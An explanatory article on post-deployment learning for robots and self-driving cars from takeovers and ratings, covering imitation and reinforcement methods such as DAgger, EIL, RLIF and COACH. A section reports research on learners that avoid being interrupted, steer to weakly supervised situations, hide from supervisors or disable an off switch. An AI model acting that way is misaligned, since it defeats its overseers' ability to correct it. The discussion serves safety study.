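# How robots and self-driving cars learn from user ratings and takeovers after deployment

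## From a takeover or a rating to an updated model

After robots and self-driving cars enter service, their makers often keep training the machine-learning models that run them. Some of the training data comes from people's actions and feedback, as when a driver grabs the wheel, an operator steers a robot arm back to the object it missed, or a passenger complains about a ride. Engineers collect these events, train a new version of the model on them and install it on every machine in the fleet. Researchers call this post-training, meaning further training of an already trained model. Companies often call it "fleet learning", a term Elon Musk popularised in 2016 press releases about Tesla's Autopilot, according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023).

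In one such event, on a city street in China, a sanitation worker moved into the path of a car that was driving itself under human supervision. The car's planned path did not give the worker enough room, and the person at the wheel took over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents this as one of four typical cases. The others are a missed right turn, a near-conflict with oncoming traffic at night, and a ramp that curved so sharply that the car risked hitting the curb.

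The car was running a policy, which is a model that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. This one takes in seven camera views and laser scans, and outputs 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds. The car starts along the highest-ranked path, and the policy plans again a tenth of a second later. A robot arm's policy has the same form. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran one on a two-armed robot that folds towels. Their policy takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the next 50 small movements. When many machines run the same policy and its makers update it with data from all of them, the policy is a shared model, and a takeover in Chongqing can change how a car drives in Shanghai.

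### The steps of the loop

The loop starts with a trigger. For the sanitation worker, the trigger was the takeover itself, and the car saved a clip of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Other triggers are more selective. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes a small classifier that runs on the car alongside the driving network and scores the camera data for something engineers want more examples of, such as tunnel exits. The car uploads the data over Wi-Fi or a cellular network only if the score passes a threshold and other conditions are met, which may include a recent disengagement of an automated driving feature. Engineers can send out a new classifier without changing the driving software, and the patent describes a fleet collecting images of cobblestone roads within minutes. Because a patent describes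 a method its owner wants to protect, this one is weak evidence of what Tesla's cars do today.

After the upload, Ren and colleagues filtered out clips with missing sensor data or gaps in the recorded path. This removes broken recordings but doesn't screen for bad judgement, so clips of unnecessary takeovers are kept along with clips of necessary ones.

Then a person or a program has to label what the clip shows. Tesla recruits people to label images and video from its cars, with no experience required, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes software that does the sorting. A takeover clip already includes part of its label, because the path the driver steered after taking over is an example of what a person thought the car should do.

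The next steps are to retrain the model and then test it, since retraining can fail to improve a model or even make it worse. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) retrained two driving planners on seven groups of recorded driving, one group after another, using four training recipes. Across 24 runs, no recipe measurably improved a planner's driving in simulation compared with the version it started from. In one run, a planner that had passed 32 of 56 test scenarios failed 19 of those 32 after the update and passed only 4 that it had failed before.

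The results also depended on the kind of test. One easy way to check a driving model is to compare its planned paths with a fixed recording of what a human did. By that measure, one of the two planners improved in half of its 12 runs. In closed-loop evaluation, where the policy's own actions change what it sees next, the same planner got worse in all 12. Li and colleagues used recordings of expert driving without takeover clips and a small set of twenty-second scenarios, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a carmaker's updates go wrong. They are still a good reason not to ship an update just because its training error went down.

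The last step is the software update. Ren and colleagues tested their retrained model in simulated reconstructions of real takeover scenes, and they identify over-the-air updates as the way to deliver it to production cars.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of this loop for cars with no human driver. A separate model, which the company calls the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs. The company then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, tests the updated model in a simulator and releases it once it passes a safety review. Human feedback plays a secondary role, with reports from riders and local communities helping the company decide which events to examine.

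### How the policy learns from the data

Most retraining on takeovers is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. For the car, training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its planned path past the sanitation worker is closer to the one the driver took. For the robot arm, a person controls the arm remotely to fold a towel, and the model learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images.

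In reinforcement learning, the policy learns without an example to copy. It tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Waymo does this in its simulator, where the driving model receives rewards and penalties for its actions. For an arm that has to push a screwdriver bit into a holder, the reward could be one point if the bit ends up in place and zero otherwise. Gu and colleagues point out that a single success or failure at the end reveals little about which of the many earlier movements mattered. Systems of this kind therefore often train a second model to estimate how much reward each action is likely to bring. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) does so for a fleet of robots, with operators who may step in when an attempt needs correcting.

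Both methods face distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. Skilled human drivers seldom let a car drift towards the curb on a tight ramp, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from that position. A policy that makes a small steering error ends up there, and its next decision is likely to be worse because it was trained on few such examples. A robot arm has the same problem when a towel bunches up after a poor first fold. Takeovers are attractive as training data because they begin in situations produced by the policy's own actions, which ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

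### What a takeover, a rating and silence each carry

An intervention is any moment when a person overrides a running policy. In a car it is called a takeover, and the human actions recorded from then on are the correction. A disengagement is any logged switch from automated to manual driving, regardless of the cause, so the term is broader. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined in terms of a detected failure or the needs of safe operation. But the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which explains its 2026 rules, describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and says they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a test driver's takeover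 only when a malfunction or degradation of the driving system caused it.

A takeover gives a training engineer a time and a correction. The time suggests that something was wrong, or looked wrong, in the preceding seconds, called the pre-takeover window. The correction shows how one person responded from the car's position at that moment. Neither shows why the person took over or what would have happened otherwise, so nobody will ever know whether the car would have braked for the sanitation worker half a second later. Waymo makes a related argument, that human supervision can "unconsciously smooth over" situations a driverless car would have to face. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it sells driverless rides, but a takeover still prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done.

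A rating is an explicit judgement, such as a thumbs-down or a score, and contains no other information. A policy that plans ten times a second makes 12,000 plans in a twenty-minute ride. A final rating of two stars out of five doesn't show which of those plans the passenger disliked or what the car should have done instead. Training on such ratings, or on judgements that one behaviour is better than another, is called preference learning.

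The two signals can work together. In the towel-folding system of Gu and colleagues, the operator takes over when necessary and confirms at the end of each attempt whether the task succeeded. Only confirmed successes enter the training data. The log also marks whether the person or the policy produced each movement, but Gu and colleagues note that this mark does not indicate quality. A successful attempt can include a clumsy correction by the operator and good movements by the policy.

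The absence of a takeover or rating is the hardest feedback to interpret. If nobody took over, the policy may have driven well, or the driver may have been looking at a phone, or disliked the lane change and let it pass. A missing rating may mean that the passenger was content or that they never rate anything. Ren and colleagues treat uninterrupted driving as behaviour worth keeping, which seems a sensible default because most of it presumably is. But the model is then also trained on mediocre driving as a good example whenever nobody was annoyed enough to take over.

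### Batch retraining and online updating

A car saves a clip of a takeover within a minute, but its driving policy doesn't change until the next software update. Descriptions of these systems as learning "in real time" are therefore usually more accurate about the data collection than about the learning.

In *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, each update looks for the policy with the lowest average penalty on the recorded data. That average can be written as

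$$J_k(w) = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \ell(\pi_w, s_i, a_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for the internal numbers of the policy $\pi_w$. The machines recorded $N_k$ moments while running version $k$, including human interventions, and each moment pairs a situation $s_i$ with an action $a_i$. In imitation learning, the penalty $\ell$ grows as the policy's output moves further from the recorded action. Version $k+1$ is the policy whose numbers minimize $J_k$. In batch retraining, all $N_k$ moments are recorded before training begins. Ren and colleagues train this way, and Li and colleagues likewise define a post-deployment update of a driving planner as offline training on newly logged data.

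In online updating, the data set keeps growing during training. AgiBot's robots upload each attempt at a task when it ends, and a central computer trains continuously on the pooled data. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. New versions typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds, but a robot switches versions only at a safe point, such as between two attempts, because switching mid-attempt would produce a recording that mixes the behaviour of two policies. Gu and colleagues release a new version after every five successful attempts and finish a session in under an hour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports online training with up to 96 robots that uses the robots' own attempts instead of newly collected human actions.

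Whether faster updates produce a better policy is less clear. *SOP* argues that the delay between a mistake and its correction is itself a disadvantage of batch training. Gu and colleagues tested a similar claim by collecting data with a fixed policy for the same length of time as in their online runs, then training it with the same number of update steps. The resulting policy was about as good as the one updated online. On their four tasks, the benefit of online updating was that the robot improved during the session instead of after it. They used one robot and twenty trials per task, which is too little evidence to answer the question.

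The case for updating in batches is easier to see for cars. A robot arm trying out a slightly worse policy might drop a towel, and the operator beside it can step in. Trying out a worse policy is riskier in a car on a public road, and the tests that would catch a bad update take time.

### Who gives the feedback

Ren and colleagues pool takeovers by paying drivers and professional safety drivers, who have different reasons for taking over. A paying driver wants to get somewhere and may take over because the car is slow. Some Tesla owners then tap any option to clear the on-screen request for a reason, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. California expects safety drivers to monitor the road, the vehicle and the driving system at once and to take over immediately whenever necessary, so they presumably take over early and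 cautiously.

In the arrangement that Robohub describes, robots that need help request a remote operator, and one person may serve ten robots or more. The operator therefore joins a situation already under way and sees it through the robot's sensors. California distinguishes remote drivers, who drive the vehicle from a distance, from remote assistants, who advise a system that keeps control. This matters for training a model because advice gives it no steering to copy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces permitting and training requirements for both roles.

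Passengers in a driverless car cannot correct its driving. They can report harsh braking, which they can judge better than any sensor, but they may not have seen the cyclist who caused it. Someone using a laundry robot at home is even further removed from the robot's actions. They see the folded pile but probably not the folding, and they judge the result by standards that vary between households.

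With people this varied supplying the data, several things can go wrong with it before training starts:

- A takeover often comes late, when the policy has already erred, so the clip contains the mistake along with the rescue.
- Some takeovers are unnecessary, and a model that copies them unlearns a manoeuvre that was fine.
- Corrections can be clumsy. A startled driver swerves, and an operator on a remote link overshoots.
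- Most feedback arrives unexplained, and a reason picked from a menu may be the nearest button.
- Much of it is missing, because people tolerate, overlook or do not bother to report what they dislike.
- What does arrive may be unrepresentative of the roads, homes and people the shared model has to serve.

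## What a correction tells a learner, in theory

A takeover clip records the policy's mistake and the human's correction, and the policy can learn from either one. Copying the correction is the older idea. The theory behind it comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which compares a policy that only copies demonstrations with one that also receives corrections in situations its own actions led to.

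### Why copying compounds errors

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is off the road and 0 when it is on it. $J(\pi)$ is the total cost that a policy $\pi$ runs up on average, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the total for the expert it copies. $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's own demonstrations. The bound for plain copying is

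$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can affect later steps. The policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$. After that, because of distribution shift, $\epsilon$ no longer describes its behavior. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there can be nearly $T$.

With $T = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving for a policy that plans ten times a second, and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy would add 0.1 to the expert's cost if each mistake affected only one step. Under the bound, it could add as much as 10. On many tasks it would add less than that, but the worst case is plausible. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a model trains with the correct previous answer as input and then has to work from its own previous answer. With the same $T$ and $\epsilon$,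 their formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

More demonstrations may not help much either. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering controller to copy a human player on a track with no barriers. Adding more laps of human driving did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and the controller learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes.

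### DAgger and its bound

Their alternative is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations it gets into. In early rounds the expert may control some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.
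3. The expert labels every recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the next policy trains on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The bound for a policy trained this way is, apart from a constant that doesn't grow with $T$,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

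Here $\epsilon$ is how often the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the policy itself brings about, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert chooses every action after it. With $u = 2$ and the other numbers as before, the extra cost is at most $2 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.2$, a fiftieth of the bound for copying.

The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time. It starts with the policy in control for all 100 steps, gives the expert the last step, then the last two, and continues until the expert controls the whole task. Each replacement changes the average cost by at most $u\epsilon$, because the policy and the expert choose differently with probability $\epsilon$ and a different choice adds at most $u$ to the cost. All 100 replacements together therefore change the average cost by at most $100u\epsilon$.

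Comparing 0.2 with 10 slightly favors DAgger, because the two values of $\epsilon$ come from different situations. A policy that is wrong once in a thousand times on the expert's recordings will probably be wrong more often in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In this example, its error rate there would have to be fifty times as high, or 5%, for the two bounds to be equal.

The value of $u$ matters more. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a car has drifted slightly off the centre of its lane. A car about to hit someone has no easy recovery. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can be as large as the task is long, and with $u = 100$ the bound goes back up to 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most serious driving mistakes. It also assumes a strongly convex training penalty, which neural networks generally don't have.

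DAgger worked in practice on the kart track, where the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do right beside one. DAgger improved on this because its later rounds supplied those examples.

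### Letting the person decide when to take over

Step 3 of the algorithm is hard for human experts, who have to label situations afterwards or use a steering wheel that controls the car only part of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) argue that people steer worse under these conditions because the car doesn't respond as they expect and they overcorrect. In their simulated tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the human had the least control. They suggest that worsening labels were the cause but didn't test this separately.

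In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive and takes over when they consider the situation unsafe. They drive until the car is safe again, then hand back control. The method adds only the person's actions during the recovery to the training data. This is close to what a carmaker can collect from supervised driving, where nobody labels the moments before a takeover.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each policy started from 10,000 labelled moments of ordinary driving and then had five more rounds of training, with about 2,000 new labels in each. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the copying policy had one collision and left the road six times. The test used only five obstacle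 layouts, and Kelly and colleagues present the results as a reason for further testing. They also say the method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

HG-DAgger breaks an assumption of the DAgger bound. The bound requires a low error rate across all the situations the policy brings about, which DAgger can measure because the expert labels all of them. In HG-DAgger, the labels begin only at the takeover, so a policy can copy every recovery perfectly and still keep making the mistake that led to the takeover.

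*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a robot can match an expert's corrections and still need the expert to intervene. The robot can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches a place the expert considers unacceptable, and the expert takes over and goes left again. If it goes right, nobody needs to intervene. A policy that goes left both times agrees with every recorded correction, but the expert has to take over on every run.

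Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *RLIF* that HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's bound, but the counterexample rules that out for a policy trained only on corrections. Kelly and colleagues also had their 10,000 moments of ordinary driving, and demonstrations like those would presumably show the robot going right. But the policy would then learn to avoid the mistake only by copying demonstrations, and that method has the $T^2$ problem.

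### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues propose using the whole recording, including the part where nobody intervened. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains a function $Q(s,a)$ that scores each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$. Lower scores are better, and the policy takes the action with the lowest. They treat $Q$ as a kind of value function, although it only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and doesn't have to predict future costs. Each part of the recording puts a constraint on it, relative to a threshold $B$:

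- While the person leaves the policy alone, its actions count as good enough, so $Q(s,a) \le B$.
- In the last stretch before an intervention, the policy's actions count as bad, so $Q(s,a) > B$.
- During the correction, the person's action $a$ has to score better than every alternative $a'$, so $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If $B$ is 0 and an action shortly before a takeover scores −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Training then raises the score, which makes the policy less likely to repeat the action, even though nobody demonstrated what to do instead. In the left-or-right example, the first left turn now counts as bad, information that HG-DAgger lacked.

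With these constraints, a guarantee like DAgger's holds again, but for a weaker goal. The policy learns to behave well enough that the supervisor doesn't intervene, which may fall short of behaving as the supervisor would. In principle, it can learn this from emergency-stop presses alone. The proof assumes a simplified supervisor who steps in as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region and never before.

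Someone also has to decide how long the "last stretch" is. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, about three metres of driving, to match how far ahead their controller planned. If the stretch is too short, part of the mistake counts as approved. If it is too long, some good driving counts as bad. A carmaker would have to choose the length with drivers' actual reaction times in mind.

The main physical experiment used a tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn under a human supervisor. Copying demonstrations alone never produced a collision-free turn, even after 24 of them. HG-DAgger produced one after 223 samples of human control, and EIL after 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely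 of abrupt recoveries. Sirius, a later robot system, balances corrections and other data by reweighting them. The car experiment tested only one turn with one supervisor, who was told to be consistent. In simulation, EIL learned faster than all the alternatives.

The simulations also varied how readily the supervisor intervened. A supervisor who intervened at the slightest fault did most of the driving, so the policy rarely got into situations it could learn from, while one who hardly ever intervened gave it almost no information. In a separate racing game, the simulated expert scored similar-looking situations very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Of the three supervisors, this inconsistent expert is probably the most like a fleet's mixed pool of drivers.

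### Treating the intervention as a penalty

Luo and colleagues go further and don't require the policy to imitate the correction. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation earlier. Their method, RLIF, assumes that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it well. It gives the policy a reward of −1 on the step just before an intervention and 0 on every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The correction is added to the data as more experience.

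Because reinforcement learning estimates long-run reward, the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the intervention. Luo and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an action that makes an intervention certain ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. Unlike in EIL, nobody has to choose a window of bad actions, but the algorithm needs enough data to learn which earlier actions were responsible.

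The theory assumes that interventions follow a rule:

$$P(\text{intervention}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's judgement of how well things will go after an action, and here higher is better. The supervisor compares the policy's action $a$ with their own, $a_{\text{exp}}$, and usually intervenes if theirs is better by more than a tolerance $\delta$. The reliability $\beta$ has to be above one half, and in the simulations it was typically 0.95. The supervisor's own behaviour must also be good enough not to trigger an intervention. Under these assumptions the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

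$$\min\left(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^*$ is the long-run reward of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the reward the supervisor would get by doing the task, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward they would get if they could act as well as they judge. $\epsilon$ is again a rate of disagreement, here with the supervisor's actions and with those their judgement favours, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose, for example, that the three values are 80, 60 and 75, with $\delta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. RLIF's shortfall is then at most $5 + 5 = 10$. The matching bound for DAgger depends only on the supervisor's own skill and comes to $20 + 5 = 25$. So a person who judges driving better than they drive could train a policy to drive better than they do. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good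 as DAgger, but a smaller upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove that the shortfall is always smaller.

In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from a supervisor whose own score was about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good walker. RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. When the interventions came at random times, RLIF scored only 19, so most of the information came from their timing. But the test favoured RLIF, because the supervisor judged walking almost perfectly despite walking badly. With a supervisor whose judgement was also poor, RLIF's score fell to 34.

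Luo and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate. Attempts lasted no more than five seconds, and the operator watched throughout.

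### Avoiding the interruption or avoiding the danger

An RLIF policy gets the highest possible reward when nobody intervenes, whether it behaves well or behaves badly in ways that people don't interrupt.

Orseau and Armstrong studied a related problem before RLIF existed. *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay indoors although its designers wanted the outdoor work more. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again.

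"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning can be interrupted without learning to avoid or seek interruptions, and that Sarsa can't unless it is modified. Both algorithms estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if a person prevented it. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, which may be the person's override, so its estimates include any reward lost to interruptions.

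*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains this by whether an algorithm learns "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the deciding factor, because a version of Sarsa that uses the action the policy would have chosen next also ignores overrides without being off-policy. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward learn to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. An agent trained this way can favour actions that don't trigger an override, or steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch.

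These results don't apply to RLIF because they assume a correct task reward that is separate from the interruptions, and in RLIF the reward comes from the interruptions themselves. RLIF uses an off-policy algorithm, which can ignore the change of action in an override but not the −1 reward that comes with it. The policy therefore learns to avoid interruptions, which is how the method is designed to work.

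Avoiding interruptions is the same as avoiding danger when the supervisor intervenes in every bad situation and no others, and when the policy can make interventions less likely only by acting better. RLIF comes close to assuming this explicitly. Both conditions probably held well enough in the peg and cloth tasks, where an operator watched every short attempt.

That assumption is much less safe for a car. Drivers' attention varies, and if they watch less closely on empty motorways at night, they will penalise the same poor driving less often there. The policy could then learn a lower standard for those roads, even with no information about the driver. *Parenting* (2019) tests a small version of this, in which an agent loses 10 points for taking a forbidden shortcut when a supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is away. Penalties also depend on how noticeable the behaviour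 is. A driver may take over when the car passes a cyclist safely but abruptly, but not when it follows the car in front slightly too closely. A car that stops and waits gets no penalties unless its driver also takes over for slowness.

These works rely on proofs and toy worlds, and none shows a real robot or car learning to evade its supervisor. A driving policy normally has no way to disconnect the steering wheel, and seems more likely to drift gradually towards whatever drivers tolerate. A separate reward for progress and safety would counteract some of this drift, because the policy would then lose points for bad driving that nobody interrupted.

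Another option is to have people judge the behaviour itself. In a second test in *Parenting*, the agent could press a button that removed the risk of interruption. Trained on human-style preferences between clips of its behaviour, it never pressed the button in 100 trials, because the judge would never prefer a clip of it doing so. This depends on the judge recognising evasion. HG-DAgger avoids the incentive because it trains the agent to copy corrections and doesn't reward it for being left alone. EIL penalises the actions before a takeover but doesn't add up future penalties, so the agent should have less incentive to seek out poorly supervised situations than in RLIF.

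### When people intervene, and what silence means

EIL and RLIF both depend on an assumption about when people step in. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method called MILE that estimates from the data when they do. It builds on the observation that people act on what they expect the robot to do. Someone who sees an arm moving quickly towards a full glass of water will probably grab the controls, but would be less likely to if the glass were empty.

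In simplified form, the model puts the probability that a person intervenes at $\Phi(g - c)$. Here $g$ is how much better the person considers their own action than the one they expect from the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, a person who expects a serious mistake ($g = 3$) intervenes about 98% of the time. If $c$ rises to 3, they intervene only half the time, so they stay silent about the same mistake roughly twenty times as often.

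MILE trains one neural network for the policy and another for the person's expectations of the robot, and discards the second after training. When a real robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole, MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds. USC RASC also reports a study with ten participants, who were in control roughly 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network or a constant guess that nobody would intervene. A study of ten people watching one slow task is limited evidence for a model of drivers, but drivers' takeovers also depend on what they expect the car to do. A driver who wrongly expects the car not to brake will take over from a policy that was about to brake, and that takeover reveals more about the driver's trust than about the policy.

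The absence of a correction can mean approval, inattention or tolerance. To estimate the effect of inattention, suppose 5% of a car's manoeuvres are bad, and an attentive driver takes over in 90% of those and never in the others. About 0.5% of the manoeuvres without a takeover are then bad. The figure rises to 2.8% if the driver watches only half the time, and to 5% if nobody is watching. The makers need to find the bad manoeuvres, but the half-attentive driver misses more than five times as many as the attentive one, and these enter the data as approved behaviour.

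RLIF's theory models inattention only as random error, with the same chance of a missed intervention at every bad step. It requires $\beta$ to be above one half partly because it uses one number for both missed and unnecessary interventions. A driver who catches 40% of bad actions and interrupts 1% of good ones still gives good actions a higher average reward. The bigger problem is that lapses of attention last for a while and cluster on particular roads and at particular times, so more data of the same kind won't average them out.

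All three models include tolerance, as the threshold $B$ in EIL, the margin $\delta$ in RLIF and the effort $c$ in MILE. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the last term of the bound in RLIF's guarantee. A camera that monitors the driver could help engineers give less weight to a lack of corrections when the driver wasn't looking at the road. But it wouldn't help them account for tolerance, because an attentive driver who puts up with late braking leaves the same record as one who likes it.

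## Experiments with good and bad ratings

A driver who doesn't take over when the car brakes late may still give it a thumbs-down afterwards. That rating doesn't show how the car should have driven, so a policy can't learn from it by copying the driver and needs another way to change its behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested methods for learning from such ratings on computer games, small robots and chatbots.

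### TAMER: predicting the rating

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a person watches a machine act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From these presses the system learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$, an estimate of the rating this person would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate:

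$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

The policy selects each action to get the best next rating, without considering later ones. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that an attentive person already considers the consequences, as when someone presses "bad" while a car is still drifting towards the curb. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* also describes people's bias towards giving positive ratings. Because of this bias, a policy that maximises the sum of all future ratings may do better by going in circles and collecting praise than by finishing the task.

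TAMER ignores moments without a key press, because the person may have looked away or stopped training. Expert Intervention Learning instead counts the absence of an intervention as approval.

Nine people used ratings to train TAMER to play Tetris. By its third game, it cleared about 66 lines on average, whereas the Sarsa algorithm reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. TAMER's results were limited by what its trainers could teach, and most of them stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play any further.

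### COACH: a comment on the current policy

TAMER treats a rating as a measurement of how good an action is. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing green squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two runs, depending on the participant's group, it crossed the green squares, took a needless detour or took the best path. In the third run, every group's dog took the detour.

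Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Whether they praised or punished the first step of the detour depended on what the dog had done before. The median rating was +24 from people whose dog had previously crossed the green squares, −23.5 from those who had already seen the detour twice, and −18 from those who had seen the best path.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, reads a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

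$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how well things go if the policy takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is how well they go on average under the current policy. Suppose braking late for a red light is worth 2, braking moderately 6 and braking smoothly 9. Moderate braking has an advantage of $6 - 2 = +4$ while the car nearly always brakes late, but $6 - 9 = -3$ once the car has learned to brake smoothly.

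TAMER would try to fit a single value to both ratings, and with equal numbers of each it would settle near 0.5. COACH applies each rating to the policy as it stands at that moment:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's internal numbers, $f$ is the rating and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more likely. A positive rating therefore makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and no rating leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

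MacGlashan and colleagues found a case where the difference matters on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER and many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

For example, suppose the rapid rewards had added up to a predicted rating of 10 for staying, against 5 for moving. A single reward of 1 for staying would then lower the estimate for staying, and if it dropped below 5, the robot would move. In COACH, by contrast, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. A trainer also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

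The dog experiment suggests that a fleet's ratings go out of date. Passengers who remember jerky braking may praise a version that later passengers, used to smoother braking, would rate lower. A carmaker that pools several years of ratings would mix these standards.

### Late button presses

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are rating. By then a fast policy has taken several more actions. TAMER divides the credit for a press according to how likely each recent step is to have prompted it:

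$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the person's delay, and step $i$ lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the press. In a test with a simulated car climbing a hill, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The car took a new action about every 0.15 seconds. If a press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

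COACH instead applies each rating to the action taken a fixed time earlier, about 0.2 seconds on the wheeled robot, and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight of an ordinary rating fell by 5% per step, to about a third for actions another 0.7 seconds back. A special, stronger reward faded so slowly that it affected actions from the whole training session.

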